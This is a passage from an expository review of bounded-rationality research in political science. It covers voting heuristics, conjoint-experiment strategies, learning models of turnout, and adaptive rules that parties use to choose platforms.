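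The definition of a correct vote is open to dispute. The calculation includes party loyalty, so a respondent's vote can count as correct because she always votes for her party, even if she never asks what it stands for. If she supports a tariff only because she is mistaken about who pays it, the measure still treats her support as a genuine preference and counts her vote as correct. A voter who cares only about abortion may be marked wrong because the researchers also count other issues. The participants' own verdicts avoid that problem, but people dislike admitting mistakes, and some of the 70 percent may have stood by their choice only because they had just made it.

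In a 2001 article, *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making*, Lau and Redlawsk tested whether five shortcuts improve votes: party, ideology, endorsements, standing in the polls and the candidate's appearance. Almost everyone used some of them, especially when the choice was complicated. Shortcuts generally raised the chance of a correct vote for participants who knew a lot about politics and lowered it for novices. In one experimental situation, however, shortcuts misled the experts.

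This is a problem for Popkin, who saw shortcuts as a substitute for knowledge. An endorsement from a teachers' union helps only a voter who knows roughly what the union wants and whether she wants it too. The label "liberal" is useful to someone who knows which policies usually go with it. The insurance cue in California may have worked so well because almost any driver can guess what an insurance company wants.

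Bower-Bir and D'Amico (2013), in *A Tool for All People, but Not All Occasions*, blame the result on poor measurement of when people use a shortcut. They argue that, in theory, a shortcut should serve people equally well whatever their political knowledge. They have a point about measurement, since researchers can tell from a record of clicks that a participant opened an endorsement, but not whether she gave it any weight. But it is less clear why every shortcut should be equally useful to everyone, since some require a lot of background knowledge.

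### Deciding on one feature

The measure of correct voting adds up many considerations. In *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice*, Nidhi Banavar and Kirk Bansak (2026) of the University of California, Berkeley, examined whether voters do the same. They used a conjoint experiment, a common type of survey in which people choose between two invented options whose features vary at random. Participants chose which of two immigrants to admit, which of two candidates to support in a Senate primary, and which of two climate policy packages they preferred. Each option had six features with two possible values, such as a candidate in her 50s or her 70s. Each participant made 30 choices on each subject.

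Suppose a voter prefers younger candidates, experienced candidates and women, and that these matter to her in the proportions 5, 4 and 2. She has to choose between an inexperienced man of 50 and an experienced woman of 70. Banavar and Bansak's statistical model allows for four ways of deciding:

- **Weighing everything.** The man scores 5 for his age, and the woman scores 4 + 2 = 6, so the voter chooses the woman. Banavar and Bansak call this the rational strategy.
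- **Counting.** The woman has two of the features the voter likes and the man has one, so again she chooses the woman.
- **Take-the-best.** The voter looks at age, which matters most to her, and chooses the man. She goes on to experience only if the candidates are equally old. (This is Gigerenzer's rule, applied to a question without a right answer.)
- **Guessing.** Her choice is a coin toss.

From a person's 30 choices on a subject, the model infers which features she cares about, which values she prefers, and how probable each of the four strategies is. Banavar and Bansak recruited American adults through Prolific, an online panel, 1,964 in July 2024 and 1,798 in January 2025, with quotas for age, sex and political affiliation. In the first experiment, the two options either differed on all six features or had one to three in common. These are the average shares for the three subjects:

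| | All six features differ (960 people) | Some features the same (1,004 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 53.7% | 44.6% |
| Counting | 14.3% | 13.3% |
| Weighing everything | 29.8% | 39.9% |
| Guessing | 2.2% | 2.2% |

The second experiment repeated the condition in which all six features differ and found a similar pattern. It also asked 887 people to rate each option from 1 to 7 before choosing, and fewer of them used take-the-best. Some seem to have weighed more features and others to have lost interest and guessed, though the evidence for these two shifts is less robust. Take-the-best remained the most common strategy in all four conditions and on all three subjects.

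The press covered the study in October 2026. *Most Americans take shortcuts on complex political issues* (Kumar, 2026) reported that 68 percent used shortcuts, nearly 54 percent decided mostly on one feature, and just under 30 percent weighed everything. These figures are accurate for the 960 people in the first column of the table, but the article presented them as results from a study of nearly 3,800. The headline *Many people judge candidates and policies by a single deciding feature* (Dolan, 2026) is safer because "many" is accurate for every condition.

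We cannot fully tell from choices alone how someone made them. A voter who weighs all six features in the proportions 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 makes exactly the same choices as someone who looks only at the most important one, because its weight exceeds the other five combined (31). When Banavar and Bansak simulated such voters, their model classified them as take-the-best. It also classified most simulated voters who chose at random as counters, so guessing is probably more common than the table suggests.

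Response times are better evidence of how people decided. Those classified as weighing everything were slowest, followed by counters, users of take-the-best and guessers. When the options had some features in common, only the take-the-best group slowed down. This is to be expected if they were going down a list, since they would sometimes have to look at a second or third feature, while the others had the same work as before.

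Most participants did not stick to one strategy. The model assigned 67 percent of people different strategies for different subjects when all features differed, and 76 percent when some were the same. "You can't put people into buckets," Banavar told Kumar. But some of this switching must be classification error. If the model were right about each subject 85 percent of the time, only about 61 percent of people who never changed strategy would be classified the same way on all three subjects (0.85³), and nearly 40 percent would appear to switch. The model also classifies simulated weighers correctly less often when some features are the same (69 percent, against 93 percent when all differ), which may partly explain why switching looks more frequent in that condition. Errors on this scale would still not account for all the switching.

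Banavar and Bansak found that personal characteristics did little to predict which strategy people would use. Older people were slightly more likely to use take-the-best, but the difference was statistically significant in only two of twelve tests after a correction for multiple testing. People also appeared to use take-the-best more on subjects they found simple.

A voter who compares two candidates only on the feature she cares about most loses little if some features matter much more to her than others. Suppose that six features matter to her in the proportions 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and that on each of them she is equally likely to prefer either candidate. Deciding on the top feature alone then gives the same answer as weighing all six in 25 cases out of 32, or 78 percent. The figure falls to 66 percent if all six matter equally, and rises to 100 percent if the proportions are 32, 16, 8,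 4, 2 and 1.

Having little information probably hurts voters' choices less in real elections than in this conjoint experiment. Real candidates' positions usually go together, so a voter who knows where someone stands on abortion can often guess their views on guns and taxes. The experiment deliberately breaks those links by drawing each feature at random.

### Surveys that average over different voters

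Political scientists usually summarise a conjoint experiment by the average effect of each feature on the chance that people choose an option. Bansak and his co-authors have shown that this average combines the direction and intensity of people's preferences. It is a legitimate summary of a population, but it doesn't show what any individual prefers.

If women candidates win 52 percent of the choices in a survey and men 48 percent, each respondent may slightly favor women. Or 90 percent of respondents may ignore gender, while 7 percent always choose the woman and 3 percent always choose the man. Women then win half of the 90 percent plus the 7 percent, which is also 52 percent. A party that replaces a man with an equally qualified woman gets the same net gain in both cases. In the second case, though, the few voters who decide on gender will not respond to anything else about the candidate,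 and a message about gender would not affect the other 90 percent.

Banavar and Bansak use immigration as an example. On average, Americans in such surveys prefer refugees to economic migrants and skilled migrants to unskilled ones. Their results suggest that the two averages come mostly from different people, some deciding only on the reason for migrating and others only on skills, rather than from a typical citizen who balances compassion against economic advantage. A policy designed as a compromise for that typical citizen might therefore please few people.

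None of this makes the average effects wrong, and it may explain why they are so stable, since someone who decides on one feature can ignore any others the researcher adds. Researchers had worried that people overwhelmed by detail would answer carelessly. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Breaking Point?*, tested how many features people can handle, using choices among Senate candidates and hotel rooms. *Using eye tracking to understand decision making in conjoint experiments* recorded where people looked as they compared presidential candidates. As the tables grew, people concentrated on the features that mattered to them and skipped others, and their choices stayed fairly stable.

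A survey's design can change what it measures. Letting two candidates share a feature, or asking for ratings first, made Banavar and Bansak's participants look at more of the information, although nothing suggests that their political opinions had changed. Asking people how they decide does not solve the problem, because the weights participants said they gave to each feature were much more even than those the model estimated from their choices. Banavar and Bansak propose estimating each person's strategy and priorities first and averaging afterwards. Their method needs 30 choices from each respondent and features with only two values, but most political surveys ask far fewer questions and offer more varied answers.

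## Why do people vote when one vote almost never decides?

Downs's argument about information also applies to voting itself. Voting takes time and effort, if only half an hour and a walk. A citizen who cares only about the result should vote if *PB* is greater than *C*, where *P* is the chance that her vote decides the election, *B* is what her side's victory is worth to her, and *C* is the cost of voting. For the selfish swing-state voter with $10,000 at stake, *PB* is a cent at most, so she should stay home. Yet turnout in American presidential elections was about 52 to 62 percent for most of the past century (Meir and Ghalme, 2025, *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention*). The political scientist Morris Fiorina called turnout "the paradox that ate rational choice theory".

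### Why a fully rational electorate mostly stays home

The chance of casting a pivotal vote depends on how many other people vote. If everyone else stayed home, a single vote would decide the election. In papers published in 1983 and 1985, Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal therefore modelled turnout as a game between two teams. The team with more votes wins, and a coin toss settles a tie. Every member of the winning team benefits, whether or not she voted, and everyone who votes spends time and effort doing so.

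Suppose victory is worth 1 and voting costs 0.25. If nobody votes, each citizen has an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. Any one of them could get 0.75 by voting, so everyone abstaining is not an equilibrium. Everyone voting is an equilibrium only if the two sides are exactly equal. If 5,001 Democrats and 5,000 Republicans all vote, the Republicans lose whether or not any one of them votes, so each would do better by abstaining.

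Equilibria with high turnout can still exist when the sides are unequal, but they require some citizens to choose at random between voting and staying home, with exactly the right probabilities, and members of the same party to follow different strategies. Palfrey and Rosenthal showed in 1985 that these equilibria disappear once citizens are unsure of one another's preferences and costs. The economist Roger Myerson showed in 1998 that uncertainty about the number of voters has the same effect.

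Uncertainty about how others will vote makes a tie unlikely because it spreads the possible results over many margins. If a million other people vote, each equally likely to support either side, the chance of an exact tie is about 1 in 1,250, even though the race is as evenly balanced as possible. Breaking a tie raises a side's chance of winning from one half to certainty, so if winning is worth 1, the vote is worth about 0.0004, far less than its cost of 0.25. That cost would exceed the vote's value whenever more than two other people voted.

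### Changing what voters want

The best-known answer is that people also get satisfaction from doing their civic duty. In 1968, William Riker and Peter Ordeshook added this satisfaction to the model as a term *D*, so that a person votes if *PB* − *C* + *D* > 0. Anyone whose sense of duty outweighs the cost will vote, however small *P* is. In *A Behavioral Model of Turnout*, Bendor, Diermeier and Ting (2003) accept that duty probably explains some turnout, but they find it "theoretically shallow" to explain what people do by saying that they have a taste for doing it. Unless researchers measure duty separately, they can choose a *D* to fit any turnout. Duty alone also doesn't explain why someone votes for president but skips the school board election.

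A deeper answer is that voters also care about their fellow citizens, as in Gelman's argument about the value of information. *Are They Willing to Participate?* (Raeisi Sarkandiz, 2025) reviews a 2007 article by Aaron Edlin and colleagues that applies this idea to turnout. In a close race, *P*, the chance that one vote decides, is roughly 10 divided by the number of voters. Doubling a country's size would halve *P* but double the number of people who benefit, so the expected total benefit of a vote would stay the same. Each abstention also makes the remaining votes more likely to decide the election, which partly offsets falls in turnout. This account predicts higher turnout when more is at stake, but it assumes voters can roughly estimate both a tiny probability and a huge benefit.

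John Ferejohn and Fiorina proposed in 1974 that voters ignore probabilities and minimise their greatest possible regret. In their model, a citizen values her candidate's victory at 1, a tie at 0.5 and a defeat at 0. If she stays home when her vote would have broken a tie, her regret is 0.5 minus the cost of voting. If she votes and it makes no difference, her regret is the cost. She therefore votes if the cost is below 0.25. Because this rule ignores probabilities, it implies that turnout should be as high in a landslide as in a close race, but turnout is higher in close races.

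### Learning from the last election

Bendor, Diermeier and Ting keep the pay-offs of the Palfrey–Rosenthal game but change how citizens choose. Citizens get 1 if their side wins and 0 if it loses, minus 0.25 if they voted. In the simulations, each pay-off also includes a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1.

Every citizen has a propensity *p*, which is the probability that she votes at the next election, and an aspiration *a*, which is Simon's threshold for a satisfactory pay-off. After an election she compares her pay-off *π* with *a*. If *π* is at least as high as *a*, her action succeeded and she becomes more likely to repeat it:

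*p′* = *p* + *α*(1 − *p*)

If *π* is lower than *a*, her action failed and she becomes less likely to repeat it:

*p′* = *p* − *βp*

These rules apply to whichever action she took. For someone who stayed home, they change the propensity to stay home, and the propensity to vote moves the opposite way. Her aspiration then moves towards the pay-off she has just received:

*a′* = *λa* + (1 − *λ*)*π*

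The standard settings are *α* = *β* = 0.1 and *λ* = 0.95, so aspirations move slowly. Each citizen also has a 1 percent chance of not adjusting her propensity, and the same chance of not adjusting her aspiration, because she may be distracted. Citizens do not estimate the chance of being pivotal, predict what others will do or apply Bayes' theorem.

Bendor and colleagues describe an electorate of 5,000 Democrats and 5,000 Republicans who almost never vote. Everyone has a propensity of 0.01 and an aspiration of 0.5. At the first election, 50 Democrats and 49 Republicans turn out, and the Democrats win. Leaving out the random amounts, the rules change people as follows:

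| After the first election | People | Pay-off | Result | New propensity to vote | New aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats who voted | 50 | 0.75 | success | 0.109 | 0.5125 |
| Democrats who stayed home | 4,950 | 1 | success | 0.009 | 0.5250 |
| Republicans who voted | 49 | −0.25 | failure | 0.009 | 0.4625 |
| Republicans who stayed home | 4,951 | 0 | failure | 0.109 | 0.4750 |

The last row matters most. These Republicans began with a 0.99 propensity to stay home. Staying home led to a poor result, so that propensity drops by a tenth, to 0.891, and their propensity to vote rises to 0.109.

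At the second election, about 540 Republicans and 50 Democrats vote, and the Republicans win easily. Nearly all the Democrats have now lost after staying home, so their propensity to vote rises from 0.009 to 0.108. Among the Republicans, the propensity to vote rises to 0.198 for those who voted and falls slightly to 0.098 for those who stayed home, which leaves the party's average unchanged. At the third election, each side can expect about 540 votes. Turnout has gone from 99 to 590 to about 1,080, and each increase came from losers who had stayed home. Bendor and colleagues call this loser-driven mobilisation.

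The rules also determine where this stops, as long as everyone finds winning satisfactory and losing unsatisfactory. Suppose all the losers have the same propensity *p* to vote. A loser votes with probability *p* and then lowers her propensity by *αp*, or stays home with probability 1 − *p* and then raises it by *α*(1 − *p*). The average change is *α*(1 − *p*)² − *αp*² = *α*(1 − 2*p*), which is positive when *p* is below one half and negative when it is above. For winners the average change is zero. As the parties take turns losing, the propensities of both drift towards one half.

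In the simulation with a million citizens, turnout was about 50 percent. It was about the same with 5,000 citizens on one side and 5,001 on the other, so the result does not depend on the special equilibrium in which everyone votes when the sides are equal in size. The result also held when all citizens started with aspirations so low that they were satisfied to stay home and lose. Losers who stay home get 0 on average, which is more than these citizens expect, so their aspirations rise until losing disappoints them. With faster learning (*α* = 0.4), almost half the citizens were voting by the sixth election.

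A model meant to replace the rational one should also reproduce its correct predictions, such as lower turnout when voting is more costly. This model does, but the effect of cost is weak. Raising the cost from 0.05 to 0.8 lowers turnout only from 49.8 to 41.6 percent, because people's aspirations fall along with their pay-offs. Turnout is also higher in committees of fewer than 100 people, where a single vote often changes the result.

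### Complacent winners and disappointed dutiful voters

Success raises aspirations, and that can undo the mobilisation. If a citizen with an aspiration of 0.5 stays home while her side wins fourteen elections in a row, her aspiration passes 0.75, the payoff for voting and winning. From then on, only winning without voting satisfies her. Long-term losers' aspirations sink instead, until losing without voting is acceptable, so they stop voting too.

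This happens most when one party is much larger. The first four columns below come from the simulations, and the last is the share of votes calculated from those averages.

| Democrats | Republicans | Democratic turnout | Republican turnout | Democratic share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,500 | 4,500 | 41.4% | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| 6,000 | 4,000 | 32.5% | 47.0% | 50.9% |
| 7,000 | 3,000 | 21.0% | 44.4% | 52.5% |

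In the model, turnout falls as elections become more one-sided, as it does in reality. But a party supported by 70 percent of citizens would win only about 52 percent of the votes, whereas real safe seats regularly produce landslides.

The model also predicts, surprisingly, that dutiful citizens vote less often if they care about winning. Suppose that voting is a pleasure worth 0.25 instead of a cost. A fully rational citizen would then always vote, but turnout in the simulation is about 75 percent if winning is worth 1 and about 80 percent if winning is worth nothing. Someone who votes purely from duty gets what she wants from voting at every election, while someone who also wants to win may vote, lose and be less willing to vote next time. Researchers could test this by comparing turnout among dutiful citizens who care about the result and those who don't.

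The model also predicts that turnout can fall in new democracies, where people may expect elections to transform their lives. If their aspirations are higher than any possible pay-off, both voting and staying home always count as failures. With a starting propensity to vote of 0.8, the average propensity then drops by 0.06 after one election, by the same formula as for losers.

### Why the model needs chance

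Without the small random amounts in the pay-offs, the model would make no definite prediction. Bendor and colleagues proved in 2002 that in a game with fixed pay-offs, this kind of learning can sustain any outcome forever.

In this model, any pattern of voting can repeat indefinitely, even one in which a single Democrat votes and a million Republicans stay home. Suppose each person starts with a propensity of 1 for her action in that pattern and an aspiration equal to the pay-off it brings her. Everyone then acts as planned and gets what she aspired to, which counts as a success. Propensities cannot rise above 1 and aspirations already match pay-offs, so the next election is identical and the Democrat wins again. The same construction works for a turnout of 3 percent or 97 percent, so a researcher could match any observed turnout by choosing suitable starting values. Bendor and colleagues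 point out that many earlier simulations of learning have this defect.

Random pay-offs remove the dependence on starting values. Sooner or later, a citizen gets slightly less than she aspired to, becomes less likely to repeat her action and tries the other one. Bendor and colleagues proved that turnout then settles into a single long-run distribution, wherever it starts. That distribution still depends on the cost of voting, the speed of learning and the form of the learning rule. Critics took up the form of the learning rule.

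### Habitual voters

James Fowler's *Habitual Voting and Behavioral Turnout* (2006) traced the turnout of 50 percent to the learning rule. If a citizen has a propensity of 0.1 and *α* = 0.1, a successful vote raises her propensity by 0.09, and a failed one lowers it by only 0.01. It could stay at 0.1 only if she had nine failures for every success. But aspirations rise after successes and fall after failures, so successes and failures tend to be about equally common. One more vote then raises her propensity to 0.14 on average, and it keeps rising until it reaches one half. High propensities fall toward one half for the same reason. In 1,000 simulations with the standard settings, 98 percent of citizens ended up closer to 0.5 than to either 0 or 1.

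People with a propensity near one half vote as if they tossed a coin each time, but real people are more consistent. In official turnout records for 1,999 residents of South Bend, Indiana, covering six general elections between 1976 and 1984, Fowler found that more than half voted every time or never. When he adjusted the cost of voting in the 2003 model until average turnout matched South Bend's 49 percent, only 4 percent of the simulated citizens made the same choice six times, close to the 3 percent expected from coin tosses. In a national survey that followed the same people through the 1972, 1974 and 1976 elections, about 70 percent voted in all three or in none, compared with the 25 percent expected if their choices were independent.

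People may vote or abstain consistently because of lasting differences in income, education or interest in politics, rather than because of learning. Fowler notes that studies which tried to control for such differences, including a randomised field experiment, still found that voting once makes people more likely to vote again. Giving the simulated citizens different voting costs would probably not make the 2003 rule produce steady behaviour, since even a sixteenfold increase in everyone's cost changed turnout by only eight points.

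Fowler changes one part of the rule, so that a success adds *α* to the propensity of the action taken and a failure subtracts *α*, whatever the propensity was before, within the limits of 0 and 1. With *α* = 0.1, successes and failures balance at any propensity between 0.1 and 0.9. Nothing pulls propensities back to the middle, so some drift close to 0 or 1 and stay there for many elections. About 35 percent of his simulated citizens made the same choice in all six general elections, well short of the share in South Bend but far above 4 percent. He also tried 100,000 random combinations of settings, and the best version of his rule fitted the South Bend records more closely than the best version of the 2003 rule.

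The change also lowers turnout when voting is expensive:

| Cost of voting (victory is worth 1) | Turnout, 2003 rule | Turnout, Fowler's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 49.8% | 47.1% |
| 0.25 | 48% | 26% |
| 0.80 | 42% | 6% |

Learning thus still explains why many people vote when the cost of voting is low. The claim that half of them will vote almost regardless of the cost came largely from the 2003 rule, under which about a third would vote even if the cost exceeded the whole benefit of winning. Bendor and colleagues had tried to guard against this objection by proving that turnout rises under a broad class of learning rules. But one of those proofs requires that nobody's propensity to vote exceed one half, and Fowler found that this condition never held in his 100,000 simulations.

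Shikano and Kittel (2016) compared the two rules in *Dynamics of Voting Propensity*, using a laboratory experiment in which participants repeatedly decided whether to vote. The results were mixed but favoured Fowler's rule. Shikano separately simulated that rule in *The Emergence of Habitual Turnout Behavior from an Adaptive Learning Model* and found that elections alternate between close races and one-sided phases, which produce different types of voter. The speed of learning determines how long each phase lasts, and so how many people become habitual.

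*A Behavioral Theory of Elections* (2011), by Bendor, Diermeier, Ting and David Siegel, adds candidates, which the 2003 article lacked. According to the Kellogg School of Management (2011), where Diermeier taught, neither voters nor candidates in the book perform "heroic feats of computation", and both adapt their choices to experience. The book still explains turnout mainly through loser-driven mobilisation. National turnout figures cannot test that idea, since many processes could produce the same total. A better test would follow individuals and check whether nonvoters whose side lost are more likely to vote next time than nonvoters whose side won.

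### Misjudging the chance of deciding

Citizens might also do the *PB* calculation and get *P* wrong. Duffy and Tavits, in *Beliefs and Voting Decisions*, paid participants in laboratory elections in a way that rewarded honest estimates of their chance of being pivotal. Those who thought the chance was higher were more likely to vote. (Other laboratory elections have tested whether turnout fits quantal response equilibrium.)

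Meir and Ghalme study how such mistakes affect turnout in a large electorate. In their model, a citizen votes if her cost of voting, divided by the value she places on victory, is no greater than her perceived chance of deciding the election. That perceived chance depends on the expected number of voters and the expected margin. If it falls to zero as the electorate grows, even when the race is tied, only people with almost no costs vote, and the paradox returns. If it falls to zero when one side is ahead but not when the race is tied, turnout can remain substantial in an electorate of any size, and the elections are nearly tied.

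Suppose that 60 percent of citizens prefer candidate A and 40 percent prefer B. The costs of voting range evenly from 0 to 1 among A's supporters and half of B's supporters, while the other half of B's supporters have no costs. If everyone with a cost below 0.5 votes, A and B each get the votes of 30 percent of citizens. Suppose also that the perceived chance of casting the deciding vote is 1 divided by the product of the margin, as a share of votes cast, and the square root of the number of voters. In a country of a million citizens, turnout then settles at just over 60 percent, with A ahead by about 1,500 votes on average. If a few more people voted, A's lead would grow, the race would seem less close, and the voters with the highest costs would drop out again.

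A still loses this election about 2 percent of the time, although 60 percent of citizens prefer A, and a larger population does not reduce the risk. In a second stable outcome, people expect B to win easily, almost nobody votes except B's supporters who have no voting costs, and B wins on a turnout of about 20 percent.

The mistakes in this example are enormous, because the marginal voter thinks she has an even chance of deciding the election. If the burden of voting were at most a hundredth of what victory is worth, smaller mistakes would be enough, since she would need to believe her chance was only 1 in 200. Meir and Ghalme suggest that such beliefs may arise in part because people judge an election from the few voters they know. Someone with ten acquaintances, each equally likely to support either side, would see them split five to five about a quarter of the time.

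Meir and Ghalme also cite a large field experiment that Alan Gerber and colleagues published in 2020, which found that people greatly overestimate the chance of a very close result. But in the same experiment, polls suggesting a closer or less close race changed people's beliefs about the race without affecting whether they voted. If beliefs about closeness do not affect turnout in real elections, mistaken beliefs are unlikely to be the main reason people vote.

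Some models leave out the chance that a vote decides the election. In *Costly Voting in the Hotelling-Downs Model* (2026), citizens compare the cost of voting with the full difference between the candidates, as if each vote settled the election. If the candidates stand at 0.25 and 0.75 on a policy scale from 0 to 1, a citizen at 0.4 is 0.15 from one and 0.35 from the other, so she votes if her cost is below 0.2. If citizens and costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, turnout is 37.5 percent. If half the electorate never votes and low costs are more common among the rest, turnout falls to 26.9 percent and the distance between the candidates shrinks from 0.5 to 0.42. A wider distance raises turnout because citizens have more at stake.

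## How do parties pick platforms when they cannot compute the best one?

In the last of those models, turnout rose with the distance between the candidates, so turnout depends on how they choose their positions. In the fully rational benchmark, two parties that care only about winning and compete on a single issue both propose what the median voter, the one in the middle, wants. Suppose the issue is the tax rate, and each voter supports the party whose proposal is closer to the rate she prefers. The median voter wants 30 percent. If one party proposes 30 percent and its rival 36, the first wins everyone who wants less than 33 percent, which is more than half the electorate. The rival does best to propose 30 percent too. The economist Harold Hotelling described this pull towards the middle in 1929, using the example of shops on a street, and Downs applied it to parties.

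With two issues, there is usually no such stable position. Suppose three equally large groups of voters care equally about taxes and immigration, and each issue is measured on a scale from 0 to 10. Group A's ideal policy is at (2, 2), B's at (8, 2) and C's at (5, 8), and each group votes for the platform nearer its ideal.

| Platform | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C |
|---|---|---|---|
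| (5, 4) | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| (5, 2) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| (3.5, 4) | 2.5 | 4.9 | 4.3 |

A rival at (5, 2) beats the first platform, which looks like a fair compromise, because the rival is nearer to both A and B. A party at (3.5, 4) then beats that rival with the votes of A and C. The first platform beats (3.5, 4) with the votes of B and C, so the parties are back where they started.

*The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller 2014) covers the two theorems behind this example. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that an unbeatable platform exists only if voters' opinions balance almost perfectly around it. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that without such balance, a chain of majority votes can generally lead from any platform to any other. A challenger who knew everyone's opinions could therefore win every election, and platforms would never settle. In practice, challengers often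 lose and platforms change slowly.

### Searching with opinion polls

*Adaptive Parties in Spatial Elections* (Kollman, Miller and Page, 1992) models parties that know about voters only from polls and look for better platforms instead of computing the best one. According to *Modeling Oligarchs' Campaign Donations and Ideological Preferences with Simulated Agent-Based Spatial Elections* (Wright and Sengupta, 2013), the model had 15 issues with seven possible positions on each, or about 4.7 trillion platforms.

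A follow-up, Kollman, Miller and Page (1993), in *Political Parties and Electoral Landscapes*, had ten issues with nine positions each, or about 3.5 billion platforms. Each of 2,501 voters gives every issue a weight of 0, 1 or 2 and votes for the party with the smaller weighted sum of squared distances from her own positions. The winner keeps its platform for the next election. The loser polls samples of 251 voters to find something better near its own platform, by one of three methods:

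- In random search, it draws 40 platforms close to its own, polls each and adopts the best. Kollman and his co-authors compare this to a party choosing its candidate from among volunteers.
- In hill-climbing, it tests one small change at a time, keeps the change if it polls better, and starts the next test from there, like a campaign manager with focus groups.
- A genetic algorithm starts with many variants of the platform, copies those that poll best, swaps positions between them and makes occasional random changes. This stands for an internal debate in which politicians borrow one another's ideas.

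All three methods led parties towards the centre of opinion, whatever the pattern of voters' views. A platform's centrality is voters' total dissatisfaction with the median position on every issue, divided by their total dissatisfaction with that platform. If total dissatisfaction is 100 for the median platform and 125 for a party's platform, the party's centrality is 0.8. By the fourth election, the winning platforms were in the top 1 percent of all platforms.

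That result is less precise than it sounds, because 1 percent of 3.5 billion platforms is 35 million. If all issues matter equally and opinion on each centres on the middle position, a platform can be about one and a half positions from the middle on every issue and still fall within that 1 percent. The two parties also stayed some distance apart and kept changing their platforms.

The simulation produced an incumbency advantage that nobody had built into it. Challengers won nearly every time at the first election but only about a quarter of the time by the tenth. By then the incumbent's platform had improved, and a challenger who changes a losing platform in small steps may not reach a winning one, even if one exists. Parties converged more slowly when voters cared most about issues on which they held extreme views, as gun-control activists do. Support then has many peaks, and a party that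 accepts only small improvements can get stuck on a low one because every small change loses votes.

### Hunters and other rules of thumb

Most democracies have more than two parties. *Policy and the Dynamics of Political Competition* (Laver 2005) places several on a policy map and assigns each party one of four rules for choosing its position. A Sticker never changes its position. An Aggregator moves to the average position of its current supporters. A Predator moves towards the largest party. A Hunter repeats a move that gained votes and changes direction after a move that lost them. In *Governator vs. Hunter and Aggregator* (Lehrer and Schumacher 2018), a Hunter that has lost votes turns round and picks a random direction within the half of the map it now faces.

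To see how a Hunter moves, suppose that opinions on taxes and immigration each follow a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The Hunter starts at (−1, −1) and moves half a unit at a time. Its only rival is a Sticker at (1, 0).

| Move | Direction | New position | Vote share | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (−1, −1) | 41.2% | |
| 1 | north | (−1, −0.5) | 47.6% | carry on |
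| 2 | north | (−1, 0) | 50.0% | carry on |
| 3 | north | (−1, 0.5) | 47.6% | turn round, happens to pick south-east |
| 4 | south-east | (−0.65, 0.15) | 56.7% | carry on |
| 5 | south-east | (−0.29, −0.21) | 63.0% | carry on |
| 6 | south-east | (0.06, −0.56) | 62.2% | turn round |

The Hunter has gained 21 points without learning what any voter wants. A fully informed party would have gone straight to a spot beside the rival, on the side facing the centre, and won about 84 percent of the vote. The Hunter may get there too, but it would not know that this was the best spot and would keep moving.

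Lehrer and Schumacher report that in earlier simulations, Hunters were good at finding positions where many voters are close together, while Aggregators spread out across the policy space. The rule that wins the most votes may therefore not represent voters best. In Laver and Schilperoord's (2007) *Spatial models of political competition with endogenous political parties*, which simulates parties that can form and disband, the rule that won the most votes left citizens less happy on average than other rules did.

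A case with two parties and one issue shows how this can happen. If opinion follows the same bell curve and both parties stand at the centre, voters are on average 0.80 units from the nearest party. If each party stands at the average position of its own half of the electorate, as two Aggregators eventually would, the average distance is 0.48. But the Aggregators are easy to beat, because a Hunter could move towards the centre and take voters from either of them.

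The winner's policy would also suit the average voter less than a central one. With two Aggregators, the winning party is 1.04 units from the average voter, compared with 0.80 for a party at the centre. Lehrer and Schumacher examined whether this holds when parties have to form coalitions. In their model, parties satisfice by accepting any government they like at least as much as keeping the old one as a caretaker. Aggregators also produced the best match between government policy and voters' wishes, probably because a coalition averages its members' positions. Parties that wanted office for its own sake served voters better than those that wanted to carry out their ideology.

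### A tournament of party rules

Fowler and Laver (2008), in *A Tournament of Party Decision Rules*, asked other researchers to submit rules because nobody knows in advance which ones politicians might invent. They modelled the contest on Robert Axelrod's tournaments for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The entries competed with one another on a two-issue map in long simulations. According to Good Authority's *A tournament of party strategies*, the organisers began with Laver's four rules. In the program that ran the tournament, *The Tournament of Party Strategies* (Fowler 2006), a party dies if its support stays below a minimum for a set number of periods, so a rule has to keep winning votes.

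Parties using the most successful rule satisficed in the short run instead of maximising, were parasitic on the choices of successful rules, and never attacked one another. A parasitic party that settles beside a party with 30 percent of the vote can take about half of that vote. When several parties use the same rule, however, the successful party nearby may be one of them, and attacking it only splits votes that parties using the rule already have.

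A parasite needs other parties to find the voters, so its success depends on what the other entrants do, and another set of entries might have produced a different winner. Michael Laver and Ernest Sergenti reduced this dependence in their 2012 book by varying the rules systematically. According to Modeling Commons' *Party competition Ch7*, they added a fifth rule, Explorer, and gave the rules adjustable settings for how fast a party moves, how far it explores and its "comfort threshold", the vote share at which a leader is content not to move. This threshold is equivalent to Simon's aspiration level. In a later version, described in Modeling Commons' *Party competition Ch9*, leaders also differ in their comfort thresholds and in valence, or appeal unrelated to policy.

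### Winners stay, losers search

Simulations leave open whether the same thing would happen under slightly different rules. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray's *Satisficing and Selection in Electoral Competition* (2005) proves results for a family of rules. Two parties compete in a long series of elections, and voters' preferences stay fixed. The winner is satisfied and keeps its platform. The loser is dissatisfied and always has some chance, however small, of trying a platform it has never used. The loser may be shrewd or completely ignorant in choosing a new platform.

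If one platform beats all the others, a party eventually wins with it and keeps it. Voters reject any platform worse than the incumbent's, while the challenger keeps experimenting until it finds a better one, which it then keeps as the new incumbent. On a single issue, government policy therefore ends up at the median voter's ideal, even if neither party knows where that is.

The proof does not establish how long this takes. Suppose there are 100 possible tax rates and each challenger picks one at random. The chance of picking the median voter's favourite is 1 in 100 at each election, so the average wait is 100 elections. Most of the progress comes early, though. After ten elections, the winning rate is on average about the tenth best of the 100, or about five steps from the median voter's favourite.

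The parties themselves do not converge, because even if both adopt the median voter's ideal, one must lose and start searching again. Bendor and his co-authors show that this still holds if politicians care about policy and vote share as well as winning, and if their aspirations adjust to experience, as voters' did in the turnout model. The result fails only if politicians care about policy alone. In the adaptive model of Kollman and colleagues, by contrast, a challenger tries to maximise votes, so on a single issue both parties settle at the median and stay there, as Downs predicted.

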